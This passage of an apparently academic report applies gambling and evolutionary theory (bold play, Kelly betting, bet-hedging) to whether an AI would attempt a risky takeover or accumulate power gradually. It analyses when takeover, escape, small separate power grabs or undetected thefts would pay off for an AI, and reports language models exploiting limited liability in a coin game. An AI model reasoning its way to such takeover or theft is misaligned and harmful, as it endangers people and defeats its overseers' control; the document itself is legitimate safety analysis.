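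Ross also considered a gambler that can work instead of betting. Work takes a fixed time and earns 1 unit for certain, and the gambler wants to reach its target in the shortest average time. When p is at most one half, it should always work. If it may work only when it is broke, it should play boldly the rest of the time. Similarly, an AI that faces bad odds could choose honest paid work over a gamble, which is one argument for payments like those Thornley and MacAskill propose. The argument fails if the AI's target is far beyond anything people would pay it.

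Rivals, unlike a casino, respond to a player's strategy. *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Pontiggia, 2005) studies two players who each try to win everything the other has. Staking more improves a player's chance of winning the round, but one player has a handicap. In the equilibrium Pontiggia finds, the handicapped player stakes everything in every round and the favoured player stakes 1 unit, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If the handicap cuts the weaker player's chance in each round by a tenth, and that player starts with 8 of the game's 16 units, they win overall only 22% of the time. Any other strategy would do worse against the same opponent.

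This result depends on larger stakes improving a player's chance of winning a round. If the odds of each round are fixed, it is also an equilibrium for both players to stake 1 unit. Conflicts over power probably resemble the version in which greater effort improves the odds, so the weaker side, whether AI or human, would have more reason to risk everything.

### Deadlines, discounting and changing odds

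Timid play can take a very long time. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a gambler who has 100 dollars, wants 200 and wins 60% of bets. Betting one dollar at a time almost always reaches the target but takes 500 rounds on average. Betting everything at once takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time. Betting about a tenth of current holdings each round succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds. The gambler can finish about eleven times faster than with one-dollar bets, with almost no added risk of failure, so a gambler with a loose deadline has little reason to take a large risk.

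A tight deadline favors larger bets. Ekhad and Zeilberger find the best stake by working backwards from the last round. Applied to the gambler with 8 units, a target of 16 and a win chance of 0.55, their method gives a best chance of 55% with one or two rounds left, by staking all 8 units. With three rounds left, the gambler should stake 4 units first, but the chance of reaching the target is still only 57%. Without a deadline, betting one unit at a time would raise it to 83%.

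Discounting means valuing success less the later it comes. Suppose immediate success is worth 1 and each round reduces the value of success by 1%. In the 100-dollar example, one-dollar bets are then worth only about 0.01, the single bold bet is worth 0.59, and staking a tenth each time is worth more than 0.63. If each round reduces the value by 5% instead, the single bold bet is the best of the three. An AI's best strategy therefore depends on how much it loses by delay, which depends on the chance that it loses its opportunity altogether.

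At bad odds, deadlines and discounting usually don't weaken the case for bold play, because bold play is also quick. Yao (2007), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems*, proves that it remains optimal under both if the chance of winning is at most one half and a win pays no more than the stake. With limited playing time, bold play can fail to be optimal if either condition isn't met. A successful takeover would gain the AI many times what it staked, so this theorem doesn't show that an AI facing a deadline should stake everything at once.

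Bold play is also not always the best strategy when the odds depend on how much the gambler has. Schweinsberg (2005), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, attributes this result to Dubins. Suppose a gambler wins 20% of its bets when it holds 8 units or fewer and 49% when it holds more, so every bet is unfavourable. If it has 8 units and needs 16, staking everything succeeds 20% of the time. It does better to stake 1 unit, then 2, then 4 if it keeps losing, until it wins once and has 9 units. It has a 49% chance of reaching 9, where it can stake 7 at the better odds, and its overall chance of reaching 16 is about 24%. An AI that becomes more capable as it gains resources could have a similar reason to start small, even if none of its options is favourable yet.

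A limit on stakes can have a similar effect. Schweinsberg proves that when the odds are against the gambler, always betting as much as the limit allows is not optimal for some limits. A slightly smaller bet can leave the gambler with enough to recover from a loss in fewer wins. But he reports that in the simplest case, bold play remains optimal when the target rises by a fixed percentage after every bet. An agent whose rivals keep growing might face such a target.

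Gamblers often don't know their odds. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the win chance is. Small bets help because they reveal the odds while risking little money. An AI considering a takeover can't test its odds so safely. A small trial might alert people and lead to its deletion, and success at small thefts would be weak evidence of its chances against a coordinated response. This uncertainty gives it some reason to wait for better information, if it can get any without taking the risk.

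### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

A gambler with a target gets nothing from wealth short of it. Many AI systems instead try to maximize their total reward. In machine learning, a bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) adds a budget and requires the agent to stop when the budget runs out. If each option would eventually ruin an agent that kept choosing it, switching between them can't give the agent any chance of surviving indefinitely.

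Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, use this setting to study how survival affects an agent that simply maximises expected reward. Their agent knows the probabilities and has a fixed number of rounds, its horizon. A reward R changes its budget b as follows:

new budget = b + max(−b, R)

An agent with a budget of 10 that suffers a loss of 100 therefore loses only 10, and the game ends. The value of its position with budget b in round t is

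v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v_{t+1}(b′)

where E is an average over outcomes, b′ is the next budget and the sum includes only budgets above zero. The first term represents limited liability, a phrase from company law, where shareholders can lose no more than they invested. It favours risky actions because somebody else bears the rest of the loss. The second term represents survival, and it favours safe actions because a ruined agent collects no further rewards.

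Their main example is an AI assistant that tries to satisfy a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation when it runs out. The assistant has three possible actions, shown here with their average rewards before and after the limit on losses:

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
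| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the person. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant prefers the extremely detailed answer because it loses only 10 if the person is very dissatisfied. It prefers that answer at any budget below 50. With a long conversation ahead and a small budget, it instead asks for more detail, slowly building goodwill until it has enough to give the moderate answer.

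The theorems generalise this behaviour. With a large enough budget, the agent always chooses the action with the highest average reward. A budget that could absorb the worst loss in every remaining round is sufficient. With a small budget and few rounds left, it chooses the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the losses are. With a small budget and a long horizon, it chooses the action most likely to keep it going, provided that

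survival advantage ≥ (reward gap + V_high − V_low) / V_high

Here the survival advantage is how much more likely the agent is to survive the next round if it takes the safest action, and the reward gap is the largest immediate reward it could give up by doing so. V_high and V_low are the values of the best and worst positions it could be in next. Another theorem gives a similar condition for surviving to the end of the horizon.

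Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, so eventually even a tiny survival advantage is enough. This is plausible when a poor agent can recover within a few rounds, as the assistant can by asking questions. But if every action available to a poor agent carries a substantial risk of ruin, V_low stays well below V_high however long the horizon is, and the condition may never hold.

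They acknowledge that their terms for risk attitudes are nonstandard. They call an agent risk-neutral when it picks the action with the highest average immediate reward, risk-averse when it picks the one with the best chance of survival, and risk-seeking when it picks the one with the best upside, regardless of the size of losses. A single action can fit all three descriptions. In this report's terms, their agent is risk-neutral about its total reward throughout, and only its circumstances change.

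The survival term can change the worked case in the same way. Suppose an agent with linear utility can later gain F more units, but only if its chosen plan succeeds. Gradual is then worth 19 + 0.95F and Decisive is worth 300 + 0.3F, so the agent chooses Gradual when F is more than about 432. It does this to protect its future gains, even though it has no aversion to risk. But this assumes that both plans lead to the same future. If a successful takeover opened up far greater gains than Gradual did, those gains would be a reason to attempt it.

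An AI that attempts a takeover also has limited liability, because a failed attempt might harm many people but the AI can lose only its own resources and future. If it expects its developers to delete it soon anyway, it has very little to lose.

### Experiments and remedies

Jarne Ornia and colleagues solved several numerical examples exactly, comparing the agent's total reward with what it would earn by getting the best average reward in every round. With small budgets, the agent beat this benchmark over short horizons because it didn't have to count its full losses, but fell short over long horizons because it spent so many rounds on safe, low-reward actions. The pattern was much the same with ten randomly generated actions whose rewards were between −20 and 20.

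In another example, a silver coin always pays $1 and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Silver is safer and pays more on average per flip. But an agent with $1 and three rounds to play should flip gold first, because it then ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 if it starts with silver.

They also tested five language models on this game. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, still chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more reasoning leads models to exploit limited liability, though they don't present the test as statistically significant.

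The models' explanations only partly support that interpretation. In the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated that gold was better because their bankroll could not fall below zero. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a loss would leave it with −$9 and chose gold for the chance of a larger bankroll. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss, so it may have switched to silver because it read the rules differently rather than because it had more rounds to protect.

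The proposed remedies start from the gap between the agent's losses and those of the person it works for. Increasing the penalty for a bad outcome doesn't help once the penalty exceeds the agent's budget. With a budget of 10, the assistant treats −100 and −1,000 alike. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding a safer alternative instead. They prove that this can rule out a harmful outcome if the action that causes it has no outcomes in common with some other action. In the example, only asking for more detail leads to a neutral reaction, so a large enough reward for neutral reactions makes the assistant ask.

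They add that if the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, no change in rewards could guarantee that the person would never be very dissatisfied. Strictly speaking, a reward for mild dissatisfaction could, because only the moderate answer can leave the person mildly dissatisfied, so the reward would steer the assistant towards that answer. But few developers would want to train an assistant that way, so their point holds in practice.

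The other remedy is to lengthen the horizon of agents that plan over a shorter period than the people they serve care about. A longer horizon makes the agent value survival more, so it eventually gives up the risky action. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's current position divided by the safer action's survival advantage. In the assistant example, the agent switched to the safer action between 100 and 200 rounds.

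This remedy has a serious drawback when applied to an AI that might seek power. An agent with more to gain from staying in operation is less likely to stake everything on a bad bet, but it also has more reason to resist being switched off. The model cannot represent that conflict because the game can end only when the budget runs out.

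## Maximising the long-run growth rate

An agent that reinvests its winnings has another reason to avoid large losses, because they shrink the base for all its later gains. If it loses half its wealth and then gains 50%, it ends up with three quarters of what it had. The growth-optimal strategy, or Kelly strategy, makes wealth compound fastest in the long run. If every long-lived agent had reason to follow it, AIs might avoid staking everything, regardless of the shape of their utility functions.

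### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets tips about baseball games over an unreliable private wire. Each bet pays even money, and a tip is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. Suppose the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run of bets the share of wins settles at p, so the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

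G(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f)

per bet. The slope of G is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), which is zero when

f = p − q

The logarithm appears here because it turns repeated multiplication into addition, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly stressed that the logarithm has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

With a win chance of 0.6, the best stake is 20% of wealth. Growth is then 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or about 0.020 per bet, so wealth typically doubles about every 34 bets. A gambler who stakes everything each time has a higher average wealth, 1.2ⁿ times the starting amount after n bets. After ten bets that is 6.2 times, compared with 1.5 times for the Kelly gambler. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and holding 1,024 times the starting amount, and in every other case the gambler is broke.

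Staking much less than everything can also be too much. At these odds, if a gambler always stakes more than about 39% of their wealth, that wealth will shrink towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

Kelly showed that his gambler will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who always stakes any other fraction, and stay ahead. He didn't compare the rule with strategies that vary the fraction. Breiman (1961) did so in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, for independent repetitions of a favourable game with finitely many outcomes and infinitely divisible money. Subject to a technical condition on the odds, a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth reaches very high wealth targets in the shortest average time. The ratio of this gambler's wealth to that of a gambler using any strategy that doesn't come to resemble it also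 grows without limit.

Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, extended the results to a much wider class of payoffs. They also proved that the average ratio of any other gambler's fortune to the Kelly gambler's is never above 1. For the gambler who stakes everything on each of ten bets, the average ratio is exactly 1, even though that gambler's average wealth is about four times the Kelly gambler's.

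### The case for steady accumulation

The argument from these theorems to AI behaviour is roughly as follows. An AI that expects to operate for a long time will have many opportunities to invest its resources and reinvest what it gains. A growth-optimal strategy will almost certainly leave it richer in the end than any other, and such a strategy never risks losing everything. So an AI that wants resources, for whatever purpose, should avoid decisive action.

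Maximising the long-run growth rate makes sense only if gains compound. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his expected winnings each week, because a loss this week doesn't reduce next week's stake. An AI with a monthly allowance of computing time that expires if unused would be in much the same position. The theory fits better if the AI has money it can spend on more computing power, which then earns more money.

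Kelly's rule also needs the bets to continue for long enough to show its advantage. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a known number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich. Even in a long game, the advantage can take many bets to show. Against a rival who stakes 40% of their money on each bet at a win chance of 0.6, the Kelly gambler has a 62% chance of being ahead after ten bets, 87% after 100 and 99% after 500. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it within a year may never make enough bets to see that advantage.

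Stakes have to be divisible too. Kelly listed control over the amount invested as an essential requirement, but an AI can't divide an escape attempt into smaller bets. If it can stake only everything or nothing, the rule is to stake nothing whenever there is any chance of losing it all.

Even where all of this holds, the growth-optimal strategy need not be gradual. At a win chance of 0.95, the Kelly stake on an even-money bet is 90% of wealth, which is far too much to count as gradual. At a win chance of 0.6, a Kelly gambler still has a 40–50% chance of falling to half its starting wealth at some point. The rule also assumes the gambler knows the odds. A gambler who believes the win chance is 0.7 when it is really 0.6 will stake 40%, and its wealth will typically shrink.

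The last premise is that the agent cares about what will almost certainly happen, and not about its average result or some other measure.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent years attacking that premise. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he grants that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will very probably end up richer than he will, but he still prefers to act on his own taste for risk. If an agent's utility isn't logarithmic, a strategy that almost always yields more wealth may have lower expected utility, because the rare cases in which it does worse can matter more.

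The table shows the best stake on the even-money bet with a 0.6 chance of winning, for four agents with constant relative risk aversion. Each agent would choose the same stake whether it had one bet left or a million.

| Utility | Stake | Growth of average wealth per bet | Typical long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 20% | goes broke |
| Square root | 38% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
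| CRRA with γ = 2 | 10% | 2% | 1.5% |

The linear agent makes no mistake by its own standards when it goes broke. It values a tiny chance of enormous wealth in proportion to the amount, so theorems about typical outcomes give it no reason to stop betting. Repeated betting therefore doesn't make every rational agent behave as if its utility were concave, a point disputed in the discussion of Yass's essay.

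In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain why a longer horizon doesn't make these agents bet alike. After many bets, the share of wins will almost certainly be close to 60%, but only the logarithmic agent bets according to this typical history. The square-root agent gets most of its expected utility from rare histories with more wins, so it bets as a Kelly gambler would at a win chance of 69%. The agent with γ = 2 is more concerned with rare histories in which it does badly, so it bets as if its win chance were 55%. A longer horizon makes these rare histories less likely but also more extreme, and the two effects offset each other.

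Eden and colleagues also consider utility functions such as w − 1/w, which have no ceiling and fall without limit as wealth, w, approaches zero. Over a long horizon, an agent with such a utility function pursues rare runs of extraordinary growth, but only in ways that keep the risk of near-ruin below a certain level. Such an AI could refuse many reckless bets and still base its plans on a very unlikely success. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether it is wise to let such unlikely events decide a choice.

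An agent that always picks whatever will probably leave it better off can have circular preferences, as Samuelson (1963) showed in *Risk and Uncertainty*. Suppose X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X unless X brings its small gain and Z its small loss, which has a probability of only a little over a quarter. So the agent also prefers Z to X. Kelly's strategy avoids such circles because it ranks options by a single number, their expected logarithm. But then the fact that it will probably win is not enough to justify it.

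### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to justify the growth criterion without appealing to taste. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one individual equals its average across many individuals at one moment. Wealth that grows by multiplication usually isn't ergodic. In *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, Collins describes a coin that raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Average wealth across a large group grows by 5% per flip, but one person who keeps flipping typically loses about 5% per flip. After 100 flips, average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a person with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left.

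Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that economists overlook this difference when they rely on expected values, and that attending to it resolves many of their puzzles. He reasons that an individual lives through one history and can't collect the average of many, so they should care about the growth rate over time. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains multiply, and expected wealth when they add. Peters had noted in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that the logarithmic result is mathematically the same as Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century proposal of logarithmic utility, though Bernoulli justified it by how people value money and Peters derives it from how wealth changes. Others have since adapted the approach to reinforcement learning.

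Doctor, Wakker and Wang reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. The theory applies to a single choice by a single person, and deciding under uncertainty involves weighing outcomes that may never happen. They add that people usually care about what they can consume along the way as well as their final wealth.

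They also give a case in which the growth rate is a bad guide. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies it by ten with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. B has the lower average growth rate because its rare loss is so large. But it has a better than 99.9% chance of turning $10,000 into $10 million, and almost anyone would choose it.

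The example works because it has only three rounds. Over a million rounds the disaster would almost certainly happen, and A would be the less terrible choice. So the example shows that the growth rate can't be the right criterion for every horizon, though it doesn't refute Peters's mathematics. It is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, which also favours A.

Some experimental evidence supports Peters's account as a description of human behaviour. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) had the same people choose between gambles in two versions of an experiment, one where outcomes added or subtracted money and one where they multiplied wealth. Their choices roughly fit linear utility in the additive version and logarithmic utility in the multiplicative one, as maximising growth over time would predict.

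In an earlier version of the study, each person made 312 choices per condition, and the experimenters applied ten of them at random to determine the payment. Doctor and colleagues objected that the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one, although only the final amount mattered. The effects of multiplication are also harder to work out, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. That could explain at least part of the shift. Even if people do maximise growth, an AI with linear utility would have no reason to copy them.

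### Why a takeover attempt fits the model badly

In the worked case, the growth criterion clearly favours Gradual. The certainty equivalents under logarithmic utility were about 13.7 units for Gradual and 0.32 for Decisive. If an agent could stake all its holdings on the same lottery indefinitely, its holdings would typically grow by a factor of about 13.7 per round if it always chose Gradual, and shrink by about two thirds per round if it always chose Decisive.

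But an AI cannot repeat a takeover attempt in this way. If the attempt fails, the AI's owner will probably delete the AI, and if it succeeds, the AI has no need to try again. The law of large numbers does not apply to a single attempt, so the Kelly theorems give an agent with linear utility no reason to choose Gradual. An agent that already has logarithmic utility will still choose it.

The result also depends on the 0.01 units that remain after failure. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if failure left nothing, both lotteries would be infinitely bad, despite Gradual's much better odds. Any course of action, including doing nothing, probably carries some chance of deletion. Taken literally, then, the criterion can't rank an AI's options unless deletion leaves something that the AI values.

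If Decisive were divisible, the best stake for a growth-maximising agent would be about 30% of its holdings, which would raise the certainty equivalent from 0.32 to 4.3 units. That is still below Gradual, but an agent that could split its holdings between the two would put some into each. The agent avoids Decisive because it would have to risk everything at once, so a low chance of success alone would not protect people from an AI that could make small, separate bids for power.

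A successful takeover might also change how fast the AI could grow afterwards. Suppose its resources would double every year after a takeover but only every ten years under human control. A takeover attempt then offers a 30% chance of much faster growth and a 70% chance of no growth. Since neither growth rate is almost certain, the agent has to use its utility function to weigh the possible outcomes.

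### The opposite argument: many gambles and risk neutrality

A long future can also make a cautious agent bolder. Samuelson offered colleagues a coin flip in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused but said he would accept 100 such flips. The longer series is attractive because it gains $5,000 on average and has only about a 0.04% chance of losing money.

Samuelson proved that the colleague was inconsistent if he maximised expected utility and would refuse a single flip at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. He would want to refuse the last flip whatever had happened in the first 99. The 99th would then effectively be the last, so he would want to refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

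Agents with constant absolute risk aversion always meet that condition, because their choices between gambles don't depend on wealth. For n independent gambles, each with gain X, their expected utility is

1 − e^(−αw) × (E[e^(−αX)])ⁿ

If the average in the last bracket is above 1, the first gamble makes the agent worse off, and so does every further one. For Samuelson's coin flip, the average is 1.43 at α = 0.01 per dollar, the main example in *Risk-Averse AIs*. An AI with that utility would refuse both one flip and a hundred. It would accept 100 flips that each win $2 or lose $1, but any other expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function would also accept if the bets were small enough. As Samuelson pointed out, shrinking the bets divides a risk into smaller pieces, whereas his colleague wanted to add more risks of the same size.

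Many other agents do change their minds as gambles accumulate. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) considers an agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory, with linear utility and r(p) = p². It refuses one of Samuelson's flips but accepts any bundle of three or more, and it values 100 of them at over $4,000. Thoma argues that because people face risky choices all their lives, such an agent should see each small gamble as part of a long series. It will then act almost like an expected-utility maximiser, which, given its linear utility, means being nearly risk-neutral.

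This requires the agent to stick to a plan. If it reconsiders at every step and knows which flip is the last, it will refuse that one, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. Thoma replies that such agents do better by their own standards if they carry out the plan they preferred at the start. In real life they also seldom know which gamble will be the last, so they often can't reason backwards from it.

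Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* makes a similar case for governments. A planner might refuse to give one patient a treatment that is equally likely to lower their wellbeing by 1 unit or raise it by 2, but should approve it for 100 patients whose results are independent. He adds that a government can stop a harmful policy experiment and keep a successful one for generations, which makes experiments more attractive over a long period. Both arguments depend on conditions that may not hold, such as independent results for the first and the ability to stop a harmful policy for the second.

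In the worked case, the number of gambles can change which option an agent prefers. Suppose an agent puts each of its units through an independent lottery, choosing either Gradual for all of them or Decisive for all of them. An agent with logarithmic utility prefers Gradual with three units. With four, it prefers Decisive, by an expected log utility of 4.75 to 4.32, because at least one success is fairly likely and one is enough to make it rich. The CARA agent with α = 0.1 prefers Gradual however many units it has.

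This doesn't conflict with the Kelly argument, because the payoffs from these gambles add up instead of multiplying. Each lottery risks only its own unit, as in Kelly's example of a gambler who can bet only a dollar a week.

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that repetition often pushes agents towards risk neutrality but denies that this makes risk aversion pointless. One reason is that the series of gambles sometimes has to be very long. Offered a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101 people, an agent with square-root utility prefers the gamble only after more than 2,540 repetitions, and one with logarithmic utility needs at least 5,060. Another is that a large enough single gamble can dominate the total, however many small gambles lie ahead. His examples of rare, high-stakes choices include Truman's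 decision to use nuclear weapons.

A takeover attempt risks the AI's whole future at once, so an AI might refuse it even if it had become nearly risk-neutral about thousands of small investments. The long-run argument also fits small crimes poorly, because a single discovery can end the whole series, whereas Samuelson's colleague could lose many flips and keep betting. If an AI steals small sums with a 1% chance of detection each time, and detection leads to deletion, its chance of getting away with 100 thefts is only about 37%.

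## Bet-hedging, copies and shared risk

One AI model can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, so it may face many gambles at once instead of one after another. Whether this favours caution depends largely on whether the copies win and lose together. Biologists worked out much of the theory while studying plants and animals whose offspring all face the same weather.

### Why shared luck favours steady types

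In a hypothetical example, a steady type of annual plant leaves 1.5 offspring every year, while a variable type leaves 3 in a good year and an average of 0.5 in a bad one, with good and bad years equally likely. The variable type averages more offspring per year, 1.75, but each year's growth multiplies what the previous years left. One good year and one bad year multiply its numbers by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while two years multiply the steady type's numbers by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The geometric mean, which is the constant yearly growth factor that would give the same result, is 1.5 for the steady type and √1.5, or about 1.22, for the variable type.

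After ten good and ten bad years, the variable type has grown about 58-fold and the steady type about 3,300-fold. The variable type's average growth over all possible 20-year histories is higher, at about 72,600-fold, but most of that average comes from rare histories with many good years. The variable type has a 13% chance of being ahead of the steady type after 20 years and about a 1% chance after 100.

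The result reverses if the variable plants have good and bad years independently of one another, perhaps because they grow in separate valleys with different weather. About half of them then do well every year, so a large population multiplies by almost exactly 1.75 each year and soon outnumbers the steady type.

Most cases lie somewhere between these two. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, show that the variance of a type's yearly growth is the variance for one individual, σ², multiplied by the correlation ρ between two individuals of that type in the same year. For a large population and two equally likely kinds of year, this gives

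geometric mean = √(μ² − ρσ²)

where μ is the average number of offspring. The variable plant has a μ of 1.75 and a σ² of about 1.56, so the steady type wins once the correlation is above 0.52.

Kelly's gambler also maximises the geometric mean growth rate, but *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* argues that the case for doing so is much stronger in biology. Samuelson objected that how much to bet depends on the gambler's taste for risk. This objection doesn't apply to plants, because the fastest-growing type becomes the most common regardless of preferences. The geometric mean is a less reliable guide for small populations, which can die out before long-run growth matters. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025) finds that the variance of the growth rate also significantly affects survival.

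### Two forms of bet-hedging

Bet-hedging means having fewer offspring on average so that the number varies less between generations. *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited* (Philippi and Seger, 1989) traces the name to Montgomery Slatkin's 1974 commentary on a model by John Gillespie.

Starrfelt and Kokko explain the two main forms of bet-hedging with an example that Seger and Brockmann devised in 1987. In it, wet and dry years are equally likely, and each number is a plant's relative success.

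| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diversified | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger, because every plant does moderately well in every year. The diversified type produces dry-year specialists 44% of the time and wet-year specialists otherwise. Each of its plants faces about as much risk as any other specialist, but one group does well whenever the other does badly. The diversified type's average is slightly below the wet-year specialist's, but it outgrows all three other types in the long run.

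The classic example of bet-hedging is seed dormancy, which Dan Cohen modelled in 1966. In a simple version, good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed always survives. Average growth is highest if every seed sprouts, but then the first bad year wipes out the lineage. Long-run growth is highest if a third of the seeds sprout each year, which is also the share of wealth Kelly's rule would stake on a bet with these odds.

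Individual risk aversion differs from both forms of bet-hedging. A diversified type can consist entirely of individuals that take large risks, and an individual can play safe without bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* explains that playing safe counts as bet-hedging only if it lowers the individual's expected number of offspring; otherwise it is the individual's best choice.

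Starrfelt and Kokko describe a mother that lays two eggs, either in one nest or in two. Each nest has a 50% chance of flooding. She averages one surviving offspring either way, but using two nests makes it less likely that none survive. This does not meet the strict definition of bet-hedging, which requires the average to fall. If using two nests lowered the average even slightly, selection might not favour it, because independent floods already average out across many mothers.

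### How attitudes to risk evolve

In 1996 the economist Arthur Robson used this reasoning to model attitudes toward risk. Individuals in his model live for one period and choose between lotteries over how many offspring they have. A population grows faster when its members' risks are independent than when they all get the same result, so natural selection should make individuals more averse to shared risks than to independent ones.

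Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which individuals inherit a probability of choosing each of two actions. Risk aversion evolves if reproductive risk is correlated across individuals in a generation, and risk neutrality evolves if it is not. For the plants above, the best probability of choosing the variable option is 100% if luck is independent but 25% if it is shared. With shared luck, a lineage whose members choose the variable option 25% of the time grows by a factor of about 1.53 a year, slightly more than if they all chose the steady option.

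*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) shows that a population grows fastest in the long run when its members differ in their aversion to shared risk, so shared risk does not make every individual cautious. In the plant example, a mixture is best whenever the steady option yields between about 0.86 and 1.75 offspring.

Selection can also favour caution, though only weakly, when luck is independent. Gillespie estimated an individual's effective fitness in a population of N as

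μ − σ²/N

This is because a type's success depends on its share of the population. A very large brood increases the total population as well as the type's own numbers, so ten times as many offspring give the type less than ten times the share.

In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013), Hintze, Olson and colleagues tested whether caution evolves in simulated agents that each gamble once in their lives. Each agent inherited a number χ between 0 and 1. It received a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing, so every χ gave the same average payoff, but a higher χ meant less risk. In populations of 100, the mean χ reached 0.69 after 950 generations, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Populations of 5,000 or more developed little or no preference. But when 16,384 agents lived in groups of 128, caution evolved even if many of them moved between groups. Caution faded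 when agents had another source of fitness or repeated the gamble many times.

*Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* (2017) found no such effect of population size. A type that always received 10 units displaced a type that received either 5 or 15 in 53–56% of simulations, for populations from 10 to 1,000. This is roughly what Gillespie's formula implies, because a larger population weakens the advantage of caution but also gives it longer to act before one type takes over by chance. Population size probably mattered in Hintze and colleagues' simulations because they used constant mutation and a fixed number of generations.

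Caution did not lower the average result in either experiment, but in the worked case an agent that chooses Gradual gives up nearly 94% of the expected value of Decisive. When luck is independent, an advantage as small as Gillespie's could make up for that loss only in a tiny population.

*Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, 2026) reports a newer simulation in which the winning strategies tended to be risk-seeking. In each of 10,000 environments, 1,000 random strategies competed, with agents choosing repeatedly between two gambles. Wu and Pulcu attribute the result to risk-seeking strategies making fewer mistakes about which gamble had the higher expected value. The agents chose partly at random, and the convex utility of a risk-seeking strategy can reduce such mistakes by exaggerating the difference between a good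 option and a bad one. However, the model calculated fitness from the average result of each choice, so no strategy suffered a run of shared bad luck, and the result is weak evidence about lineages that do.

### Would selection make AIs cautious?

Bet-hedging models fit ordinary gradient training poorly, because training adjusts one set of weights to raise average reward, and a bad episode does not reduce the number of later episodes. If the plants' offspring counted as rewards, training would favour the variable option even when luck was shared.

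Developers' decisions about which models to keep are more like natural selection. These decisions could produce caution through bet-hedging only if new models inherited their predecessors' attitudes to risk, more successful models got more copies or successors, and losses affected most of a model's copies together, over many generations.

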